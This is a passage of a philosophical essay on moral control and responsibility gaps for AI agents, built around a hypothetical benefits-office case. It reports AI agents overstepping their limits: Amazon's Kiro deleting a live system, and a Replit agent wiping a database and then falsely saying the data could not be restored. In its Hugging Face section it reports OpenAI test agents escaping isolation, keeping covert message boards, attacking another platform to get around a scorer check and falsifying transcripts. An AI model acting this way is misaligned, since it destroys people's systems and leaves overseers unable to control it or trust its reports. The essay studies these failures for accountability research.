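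This argument supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion. "Moral control and ownership in AI systems" says in its discussion of autonomous systems that removing the operator means losing moral control "in many cases", but its summary states this as a rule without exceptions. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since the legislators in the earlier example, who required a home visit before any suspension, did not have to foresee every family's circumstances to control what happened.

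It is also unclear what "the loop" includes. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, one of which distinguishes technical autonomy from decisional autonomy. An agent that searches bank records for an hour without help, then only makes a recommendation, might have a good deal of technical autonomy but no authority to decide. A crude program that stops every payment after an undeclared deposit has little technical autonomy, but it has that authority. The moral question concerns the authority to decide, so a more capable agent does not necessarily leave people with less control.

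Suppose the software would stop 200 payments a day. If a person must make each decision and needs half an hour to read a file properly, the office needs 100 hours of reading a day, or more than twelve full-time caseworkers. An office with one caseworker can still say that a human is in the loop, but she has less than two and a half minutes per file.

Under the tracking condition, the office would not need her, but it would have to show that suspensions respond to the right reasons. It could take a hundred old files and prepare two versions of each, one in which the deposits are wages and one in which they are loans from a relative. The software should stop the payments only in the first version. If it has no information about who sent the money, it will treat both versions alike and fail the test, no matter who signs the letters. The office would also have to decide how many failures to accept,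 and repeat the test when the law changes.

Tracing requires the office to find someone fit to answer for the suspensions. A contract manager who has never seen the test results doesn't qualify, and neither does a supplier's engineer who thinks everything after delivery is the office's responsibility.

The tracking-and-tracing view still seems the better account of control, because a caseworker with two and a half minutes per file is in the loop but her reasons have little effect. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues still have a practical point, because a system can stop tracking the right reasons without any visible sign. For example, a new law might allow gifts from relatives while the software goes on counting them. A caseworker who read the files would probably notice how many letters mentioned a grandmother. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of control doesn't make anyone responsible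 for noticing when control has been lost. An office with automatic suspensions still needs people to read some of the files, even if they approve none of them.

### The parties behind an agent

Suppose the office replaces its scoring software with an AI agent built on a language model. The head of office tells it to "resolve all files with undeclared deposits by Friday". The agent opens the family's file, buys transaction data from a bank-data company, and queries the tax office's agent about the parents' income. It then drafts a letter and stops the payments.

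At least five parties have shaped this suspension, and each sees only part of it.

| Party | A moral choice it can make | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | How readily the model acts without asking, and what it refuses to do | That the model is deciding about rent money, and under which law |
| Deployer, here the supplier that turned the model into a benefits agent | Which records and payments the agent can change, and when it must ask a person | Why the model resolves conflicting instructions as it does |
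| Principal, here the head of office | Which goal to set, and how much harm to honest families to accept | Most of the agent's steps, and what other agents told it |
| Tool provider, here the bank-data company | How to label a deposit from an unknown sender | Which decision the label will affect |
| Operator of another agent, here the tax office | Whether its agent may answer from old or uncertain records | What the family needs, and how the benefits agent will use the answer |

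Each party can reasonably assume that another has thought about the rent. The developer expects the supplier to restrict what the agent can do, the supplier expects the head of office to give sensible instructions, and the head of office expects a product on the market to be safe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition was already hard to meet when engineers and caseworkers each had half of the necessary understanding. Here that understanding is split into five parts, held by organisations that may never speak to one another.

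These choices can be inconsistent even within one company. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe an outage at Amazon in December 2025. An engineer used Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, to fix a fault in a cloud service. The agent deleted the live system and started to rebuild it, which left customers in mainland China without the service for 13 hours. Amazon required two people to approve such changes by human engineers, but had never extended the rule to agents. The company attributed the outage to "user error", because the engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that this leaves out the design of an agent that treated deletion as a reasonable repair. Both explanations can be true, because the accident required an agent that was both able and disposed to delete the system.

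They also warn that people use the phrase "autonomous behaviour" as if it were a full explanation. People trained the agent, defined its permissions and authorised its use, so an inquiry that stops at the agent's autonomy leaves out their roles in the outcome.

Some choices in the chain may not be made by any person. Cheong and colleagues point out that an agent asked to add a feature to a program also decides how long the program keeps people's data, which looks like a technical detail. In the benefits office, the agent has to choose how many days to wait for the parents' reply. If it chooses three and the grandmother is in hospital, the family loses its rent money. The head of office may approve the week's work on Friday without knowing that the agent had made this choice.

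Cheong and colleagues ask whether approving a large change written by an agent is meaningful control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, and leave the question to future research. The tracking condition gives part of the answer. If the head would have approved the same batch whether the waiting period was three days or thirty, her approval doesn't track the length of the wait. She may still control other things, such as the total number of suspensions, because she would have noticed if it had doubled.

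Other agents make the outcome harder to control. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues note that each agent in a shared environment pursues its own utility function and may react to the others, which can push an agent towards results that nobody intended. For example, the tax office might have trained its agent to answer quickly, so the agent uses last year's records. The benefits agent might treat any mismatch between records as a sign of fraud. Each system would do what its builders wanted, but together they would suspend benefits for families whose income had changed since last year.

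### Tracing a failure through the chain

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues hold that a network stays within the field of moral agency only if people can trace the input, process and output at every node. This requirement is hard to meet in a long chain. Suppose each handoff from one agent or tool to the next has an independent 0.95 probability of preserving an accurate record. The probability that the record survives is then about 0.60 after ten handoffs (0.95^10) and about 0.36 after twenty.

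The 0.95 is only an illustration, and independence is a convenient assumption. If the same software writes all ten records, they may all fail or all succeed together, and the probability that all ten succeed could be as high as 0.95. If the failures never coincide, it could be as low as 0.50. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues write that a decision system is as strong as the weakest link that feeds it information. For records, this is too optimistic whenever the failures don't all coincide, because a chain of ten reliable records can be much less reliable than any one of them.

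Records lose detail in ordinary use because agents pass on summaries. The bank-data company may report "three deposits, sender unknown", which the benefits agent shortens to "three undeclared deposits" and then, in its letter, to "undeclared income". The second version omits the doubt about the sender, and the third turns a question into an accusation. The records also belong to different organisations, which may store them for different periods or refuse to share them.

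An agent's later account of harm it caused is also poor evidence, because it may be false. Medsker and Virmani recount how an agent from the software company Replit wiped a database in 2025, despite explicit instructions not to touch it. When the user asked whether he could restore the data, the agent said this would not work, but he then recovered it by hand. Medsker and Virmani conclude that investigators need records made at the moment of each action, including exchanges between agents.

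Even with complete records, an investigator still has to find the mistake that caused the failure, and even then the workings of each model remain opaque. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how well language models can find such mistakes. They collected failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents and had people mark the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5 percent of cases. The best accuracy for identifying the exact step was 14.2 percent, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

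A later method does better by making the model work through what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) reports that the method found the right step in about 47 percent of failures from automatically generated systems and about 29 percent of those from hand-designed systems. An investigator who relied on it for the hand-designed systems would therefore have looked at the wrong step in most cases. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best systems of 2026 would probably score higher.

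The decisive step is also a technical notion, and finding it does not settle who had moral control. In the benefits chain, it might be the step where the agent dropped the words "sender unknown". The log lists the head of office who demanded that every file be resolved by Friday only as the author of the task, and it may not record the supplier's decision to let the agent stop payments. An investigator who read only the log, even without error, would miss the people best placed to prevent the harm.

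### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No person had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could attack software, and it ran them with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products for customers. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

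METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. They were trying to get around a check in the scorer that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added to it.

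Several people at OpenAI had seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to agents using the message board, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

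On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Its staff repaired and rebuilt the affected service, incidentally erasing the message board, and then resumed the tests. OpenAI states that the leaders of this response did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. By 8 July, the agents had a new board. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the alert with Hugging Face the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

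The best opportunities to stop the attack therefore came before it started. The staff on call could have halted the test on 27 June, and the leaders of the July response could have refused to restart it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Whoever approved the weaker safeguards also had a choice. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI left them off because it wanted to measure what the models could do, and detection might not have stopped the attack in time.

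None of these people operated the agents. With 1,200 agents at work, requiring a person to approve every action would have either stalled the test or led to a lot of careless approval. The useful control was the power to stop the whole test, but the people who had that authority in July didn't know what the team in May had seen. This is close to the failure that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which a group has all the necessary understanding but no one person does.

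Tracking also failed. METR found agents that wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. If Fischer and Ravizza's terms apply to software at all, these agents were receptive to the relevant reason but not reactive to it. OpenAI describes an exchange in which an agent paused after writing in its reasoning that real, unauthorised harm was wrong. Another agent then told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

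The agents had also built a chain of command that no person designed. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of these on. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point taken on work that originated with this coordinator. All of the agents still ran on OpenAI's behalf, but many of their instructions no longer came from OpenAI.

Some of the causes predate the first warning. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating in complicated ways. People chose the tasks and the rewards, but apparently nobody foresaw what the combination would lead to.

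The evidence of how much OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes mainly from the company itself. The outside investigators had agreed to study only the agents (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They did not assess the safeguards or OpenAI's response, and they did not see the company's report before it came out.

Even the investigators' account of the agents has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. All the falsifications that the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice, so they probably didn't distort the findings, but investigators could not assume the same about a less closely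 watched incident.

### A proof that responsibility must go missing?

OpenAI could at least work out afterwards who might have acted differently. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), an April preprint, claims to prove that no fair division of responsibility exists for some combinations of people and AI agents. It divides responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which can go to both people and machines, and requires the shares to satisfy four axioms.

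- *Attributability*: someone can have a share only if their action made a difference to the probability of the outcome.
- *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and did.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one share must exceed some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to mean anything.
- *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 1.

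The theorem applies only if influence runs in a loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. If officials review an agent's output but their decisions don't affect the agent during the same round, it doesn't apply, however autonomous the agent is.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy by multiplying two fractions. *Executive autonomy* is the share of an agent's actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is the share of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that would remain if one knew everything the supervisor believes. Let A be the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop, and n the number of people and agents in the smallest such loop. The threshold is:

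A > 1 − 1/n

In their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 1 − A, because every prediction depends on an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. By the foreseeability bound, no share can then exceed 1 − A, so n shares add up to at most n × (1 − A). Attributability excludes everyone outside the loop, because only its members affect these outcomes. If n × (1 − A) is less than 1, the shares cannot satisfy completeness. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

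Suppose the loop in the benefits office consists of a caseworker, an agent that scores files and an agent that collects documents. The caseworker's corrections change what both agents do next. With n = 3, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the less autonomous agent has an executive autonomy of 0.875 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, then A is 0.70, which is above the threshold. Each of the three can bear at most 0.30 of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 0.90, and at least 0.10 is left with nobody. If A were 0.60, the combined maximum would be 1.20 and the contradiction would disappear.

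Two of those three shares belong to software. Someone who thinks only people can be responsible has to leave 70 percent unassigned, because the caseworker's share still can't exceed 0.30.

Tibebu and Shemtaga add that audits and oversight boards can't remove the problem while autonomy stays the same. They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and it held in all of them. This shows that the model is consistent with itself, as they acknowledge, but not that any real office or company is above the threshold.

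The threshold is also higher than it looks, because in a loop of three the product can exceed 0.67 only if each fraction does. By the paper's definition, this means that each agent's supervisor would seldom or never choose more than two thirds of the agent's actions, and an office would presumably remove such an agent. The paper also uses "executive autonomy" to mean the weight of the agent's own policy in its decisions. That policy might often agree with the supervisor's, so many more agents could have high executive autonomy in this second sense. The two senses are not equivalent, and the theorem seems more relevant to ordinary systems if the reader has the second in mind.

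The result depends mostly on the foreseeability bound, which is hard to accept. Suppose the drunk driver is alone on the road, has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a parked car, and hits one. Under this axiom, he can bear at most 1 percent of the responsibility, and nobody else is there to bear the other 99 percent. The axioms therefore conflict even without any AI, feedback loop or hidden beliefs. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible because he could foresee the risk, even though the crash was unlikely. Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument that fair schemes exist below the threshold avoids such cases by assuming that the contributors' foresight adds up to at least 1.

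The theorem's exclusion of outsiders matters nearly as much. It covers only outcomes that outsiders do not affect, and few of the harms described so far seem to be of that kind. The developer, the supplier and the minister who set the savings target are outside the caseworker's loop, but the suspension might not have happened without them. In the Hugging Face incident, the people best placed to prevent the attack took no part in the agents' exchanges.

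If the office adds a third agent, as autonomous as the other two, the loop has four members and the formula's maximum rises from 0.90 to 4 × 0.30, or 1.20. The contradiction goes away, even though nobody understands the system any better and it has probably become harder to trace.

The theorem therefore does little to settle the dispute over human control. It applies only where a person is in the loop, so it does not support the view that having one there preserves moral agency. Tibebu and Shemtaga call their target "single-locus" accountability, but their axioms also rule out dividing responsibility among many individuals when the shares must add up to 1.

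This does not affect a stronger form of shared responsibility, in which each party is liable for the whole harm. Courts sometimes apply it to defendants who caused a harm together, and Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this practice as a precedent for what they think highly autonomous systems will need. If the ministry, the supplier and the benefits office each owed the family full compensation, the family could recover its whole loss from any of them, despite the missing 10 percent. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest assigning responsibility to groups, which they leave for a later paper.

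## If no one had control, is anyone responsible?

Suppose the benefits office's software keeps learning after the office installs it. The supplier tested it thoroughly in January, and the office has followed the manual. In March, the software picks up a pattern from recent fraud cases and starts treating regular transfers from pensioners as disguised wages. It suspends the family's payments, and the landlord evicts them before anyone notices the mistake. Nobody chose the pattern, and suppose nobody could have predicted it. Philosophers have disagreed since 2004 about whether anyone is responsible for a harm like this.

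### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do and, through the manual, passes control to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching the device on. Someone who burns her house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is held responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. People treat that loss as an accident and share the cost.

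Machines that learn during use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the elevator had changed its own settings in response to its users. Some errors are also unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error. Matthias argues that the designer of such a machine transfers part of her control to the environment in which it operates.

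Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. In its hypothetical case, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could act unexpectedly. The commander did not order this attack and could not have predicted it. The aircraft cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

The argument that emerges from both papers has four premises and two conclusions.

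1. *Control*: it is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. *Learning*: nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. *Machines*: a machine cannot itself be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.
5. *Demand*: for some of this harm, somebody ought to be responsible.
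6. Therefore, there is a responsibility gap.

Sparrow adds that an army can fight justly only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so moral practice and the law will have to deal with the gap.

### What exactly is missing?

The family might want several things after the eviction, not only to blame someone. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps that people tend to treat as one.

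| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone involved in the suspension has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The caseworker can't tell the mother why the payments stopped |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to a forum that can judge them | The head of office can't answer a parliamentary committee because the supplier keeps the model secret |
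| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | The supplier's engineers don't think that families' rent is their concern |

Matthias and Sparrow argue only for a gap in culpability. The other gaps often have different causes, and none requires a machine that learns. A supplier can refuse to disclose even a simple rule-based program. Software also moves discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. A gap in active responsibility can exist for years before anyone is harmed.

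Even the culpability gap may be older than AI. Large organisations have long had a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who should answer for it. In *Uncovering the Gap*, Llorca Albareda (2024) argues that the AI version reduces to this problem, unless we accept AI systems as responsible agents, in which case it becomes a question about collective agency. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, treats the culpability gap and many hands as different problems. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crewman had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were to blame, but it was hard to know how much blame each deserved.

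That is a fair description of the ferry, but when many people contribute to a harm, it is also possible that none of them is to blame. Five people can each make a slip too small to deserve blame, and together the slips can cause an eviction. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are therefore right to treat AI as worsening an old problem, since each of the five has a better excuse when the software is opaque and unpredictable.

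### Is control necessary?

The handbook chapter rejects the control premise. A man who knows he has epilepsy drives anyway, has a seizure, and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter makes the same argument about a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, since she knows such weapons can kill civilians even if she can't predict when. The head of the benefits office likewise knew that software can suspend an honest family's payments, although she didn't know that transfers from pensioners would cause it. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) agrees that Matthias asks for too much control, and argues that partial or indirect control is enough to make blame fair.

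Defenders of the gap can reply that knowing about a risk doesn't make someone blameworthy for taking it. Every careful driver knows she might kill a pedestrian, but few people would blame her if one ran in front of her car and she couldn't stop. The man with epilepsy is to blame because his risk was unreasonable. Even according to the chapter, a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The chapter's argument therefore defeats the control premise as Matthias stated it, but blame for the eviction still depends on whether installing software that keeps learning was a reasonable risk.

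In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard disputes that a lack of control implies a lack of responsibility. He sees responsibility as a practice that can adapt to new technology. The strongest form of this argument is that holding someone responsible includes many activities, few of which require a culprit. Even if nobody predicted the error, the family can demand an explanation, the office can correct or withdraw the software, and a legislature can decide who pays.

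A defender can accept all of that and answer that correcting software is much like repairing a brake. The philosopher John Danaher calls what remains a *retribution gap*: people want to punish someone who deserves it, but no such person exists. Tigard's argument is a good reply to Matthias's warning that the responsibility gap threatens the moral framework of society, but it is less effective against the narrower claim that nobody is to blame for some harms.

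### What would be bad about a gap?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in the gap to say exactly when it occurs and why anyone should worry about it. He argues that neither its likely consequences nor Sparrow's appeal to the rules of war makes it a serious problem. His objection targets the demand premise, so it could succeed even if the rest of the argument were sound.

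The handbook chapter supports him with an argument about the purposes of blame. One purpose is to prevent more harm, but an engineer may be able to do that by fixing the software. Another is to affirm that the victim matters, which people can do without punishing anyone, for example by holding a funeral. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare autonomous machines with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though nobody was careless, and society accepts this if engineers have kept the risk as low as they can, both overall and for each person who crosses.

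Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. But engineers have established standards of reasonable care for bridges, while people still disagree about what reasonable care means for a system that many companies shape and nobody can fully predict. They also expect designers and operators who can regularly avoid blame to take less care. They offer no experiment to support this prediction, but it exposes a weakness in the idea that repairs can replace blame. An engineer can fix the software only if somebody notices the error, and people who expect no blame have less reason to look. Königs's challenge is most convincing for rare accidents that happen despite serious precautions, and much less so for an office that could keep using the same excuse for years.

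### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They reason that fitting blame gives people a reason to blame someone, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So if blame is fitting, there must be someone who can be blamed, and there is no gap.

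The second step is open to doubt, because a bankrupt seems to have a reason to repay his creditors even though he can't. Matthias could also reject Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's definition of a gap, and they acknowledge that other useful definitions exist. He describes a gap as a case in which nobody has enough control to take on responsibility, which does not imply that blame is fitting. Their argument therefore rules out one version of the demand premise, in which someone deserves blame and yet nobody does. But a family can consistently wish that someone were to blame and find that nobody is.

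Their explanation of why people believe in responsibility gaps is more persuasive. Some harms are accidents, for which nobody is to blame. In other cases, somebody is indirectly to blame. If a factory's managers fail to install a safety device and a machine injures a worker, the machine's operators may have a good excuse, but the managers have none. A person who deliberately arranges for a machine to do something wrong to escape blame is to blame for the arrangement. This applies to the head of office who turns the dial towards "savings".

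They also accuse Sparrow of an "anthropomorphic mistake". He observes that a human who had bombed the surrendering soldiers would immediately face a war crimes charge, and takes this as evidence that blame must also be fitting when a weapon does it. But a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody expects to blame one as they would an adult soldier.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Software should behave as if it understood why rent matters, whether or not it does. A control gap exposes other people to unacceptable risk, so designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close it. They might do this through safety engineering, meaningful human control or social control, or perhaps by building machines that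 really are moral agents.

Suppose the public would accept one wrongful suspension for every 1,000 honest families. The software met this standard in January, but since March it has wrongly suspended five in every 1,000, so it has had a control gap since then, whether or not anybody knows. If the supplier could reasonably have limited what the software learned, or the office could have checked a sample of its decisions, someone there is indirectly to blame for the eviction. This idea of a gap is also more useful than one that people discover only when they look for a culprit, because an inspector could find and close the gap before any family lost its home.

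But the proposal depends on somebody deciding how much risk is acceptable, the same difficulty Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raised about bridges. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also hold that a blameless accident always falls within acceptable risk. This seems mistaken, because five wrongful suspensions in 1,000 would be too many even if no reasonable check could have revealed them. The software would then have a control gap for which nobody was to blame, and the family would still be entitled to more than being told it was an accident.

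### Answering without fault

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that a person should have to answer to such families. They build on Maximilian Kiener's idea of *strict moral answerability*, a duty to explain and justify a harm whether or not the person was at fault. The word "strict" comes from law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence.

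Their example is an AI agent that manages a research leader's email. It handles dozens of messages an hour, so she can't review each one. Instead, she sets rules and priorities in advance, then inspects the agent's work and revises the rules and priorities. Over several weeks, the agent declines so many meetings that it cuts a student off from supervision. The research leader didn't choose this, but preventing it was part of her role, so the student can demand an answer from her.

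The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that a person is answerable for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and that she had none if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Kiener replies that an earlier chance to take precautions also counts as an opportunity, because taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons. The research leader may have had no chance to notice the problem when the agent declined a particular meeting, but she could have taken precautions against neglecting her students, even if this particular failure was unforeseeable.

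In the benefits office, the head's role includes guarding against wrongful suspensions, and she could have taken precautions before March. She therefore owes the family an answer. She might justify what happened, offer an excuse, show that the software did not cause the eviction, show that preventing it was outside her role, or apologise. She is open to blame only if she can't justify or excuse what happened. The supplier may owe the family an answer too. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that making one person more responsible leaves less responsibility for others, so the head and the supplier can both be fully answerable. On this view, responsibility need not add up to 1, although the impossibility theorem for networks of people and agents assumed that it does.

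The account has three limits that matter to the family. Baum and colleagues apply it to one person supervising one or more agents, and leave out cases where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. They also leave open who should pay compensation. It seems fair that those who benefit from a risk should pay when it causes harm, even if they were careful, but that principle is separate from their account. Finally, someone who has a duty to answer may not have a good answer. The head may be able to explain why she allowed the software to keep learning, but not why it picked out this family.

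Whether any of this restores moral ownership depends on what the head did. She chose to use the software and chose the rules she gave it, but she did not choose the suspension, and answering for it doesn't make it hers. Ownership also works in the other direction, through the way choices shape a person. If the head reads the wrongly suspended files, works out what her rules missed and changes them, she may become a better judge of such rules. If the ministry appoints an "answerable officer" who signs explanations that the supplier wrote, it has assigned a duty without restoring any ownership. If people then treat that duty as blame, the arrangement could create another moral crumple zone.

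In its own report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI partly answered for harm that nobody at the company had chosen. But such an account is worth more when the people who are owed it can check it.

### Could the machine be responsible?

The argument for a gap also assumes that machines can't be responsible. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues agree, but their claim that engineers specify a machine completely is weak for modern systems. Matthias had already observed that the designer of a learning machine may not know exactly what she has created. Zubiri's claim that people define themselves by choosing supports their view better, since nobody has shown that software does this.

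Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended the opposite view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules that govern those changes. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no beliefs, feelings or intentions. By this standard, the software that learned to flag pensioners' transfers as suspicious would probably be a moral agent.

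Floridi and Sanders think such an artificial agent can be morally accountable, but that moral responsibility requires more, so they do not conclude that people should blame it. People can respond to a harmful artificial agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. On this account, investigators can call the suspension a moral wrong without searching for a mind behind it, but the family still has no one to blame, so the culpability gap remains open.

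Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compares AI systems with corporations. Groups can reach conclusions that most of their members reject. Suppose a panel of three officials must decide whether the parents cheated, meaning that the deposits were wages and the parents knew they had to declare them. Anna believes both claims. Ben believes only that the deposits were wages, and Carla believes only that the parents knew the rule. If the panel votes on each claim separately, each passes two to one. The panel then concludes that the parents cheated, although only Anna thinks so.

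The law already holds corporations responsible for conclusions and actions that may not match any one member's view. List tentatively argues that an AI system could also qualify as a responsible agent if it could make moral judgements and act on them. He suggests regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

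The comparison shows that a responsible agent need not be a single human being. But the panel consists of people who can feel criticism and lose their posts, and a company usually has money to compensate its victims. Software has no such members and no money unless people provide them. The handbook chapter holds that it makes sense to hold an agent responsible only if praise, anger or punishment can affect it, and that they cannot affect present systems. It does not rule out that this could change. If a scientist replaced a person's neurons one by one with microchips that did the same work, it would be hard to say when the person had stopped feeling pain.

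Language models make the question harder because they can discuss moral reasons fluently. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Kilov and colleagues in which models did well on neatly prepared moral dilemmas but struggled to separate morally relevant facts from irrelevant detail. Much of a caseworker's job is to make that separation, for example by recognising that a grandmother's letter matters. Newer models may be better at this. But a model can recognise a reason and still ignore it, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack. The current evidence is too limited to justify holding such systems responsible for an eviction as we would a person, but it no longer supports dismissing the question because programmers write every rule.

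### Who disappears when the machine is named

Calling software the responsible agent can also make it harder to find the people who shaped it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term *ethics sink* for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people treat an AI system as an agent of uncertain moral status. In a traditional bureaucracy, officials give up some freedom of judgement and in return carry little blame when they follow the rules. The public can accept this because somebody higher up answers for those rules, with elected politicians at the top. If software takes an official's place and people look no further for someone to hold responsible, they are blaming something that no penalty can influence.

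Schmitz and Bryson argue that people create ethics sinks when they design systems and institutions, and that technology does not make them inevitable. A ministry that buys software that keeps no usable records can then describe its decisions as unexplainable, but it could have refused to buy the software. Matthias now also stresses the people behind the machines. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

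Air Canada tried to use its chatbot in roughly this way. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could book at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said.

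The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, it ruled that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a tribunal can hold a company responsible without identifying a careless employee or deciding whether a chatbot can be an agent.

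### Liability without a culprit

Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, but someone can be legally responsible without being morally responsible. Air Canada lost because it had been careless. But under strict liability, a company can owe compensation even if it was careful, so a court can award compensation for a harm even when no one is culpable for it.

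The European Union has extended this approach to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, as adopted in October 2024, counts AI systems as products and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the person has shown to be likely.

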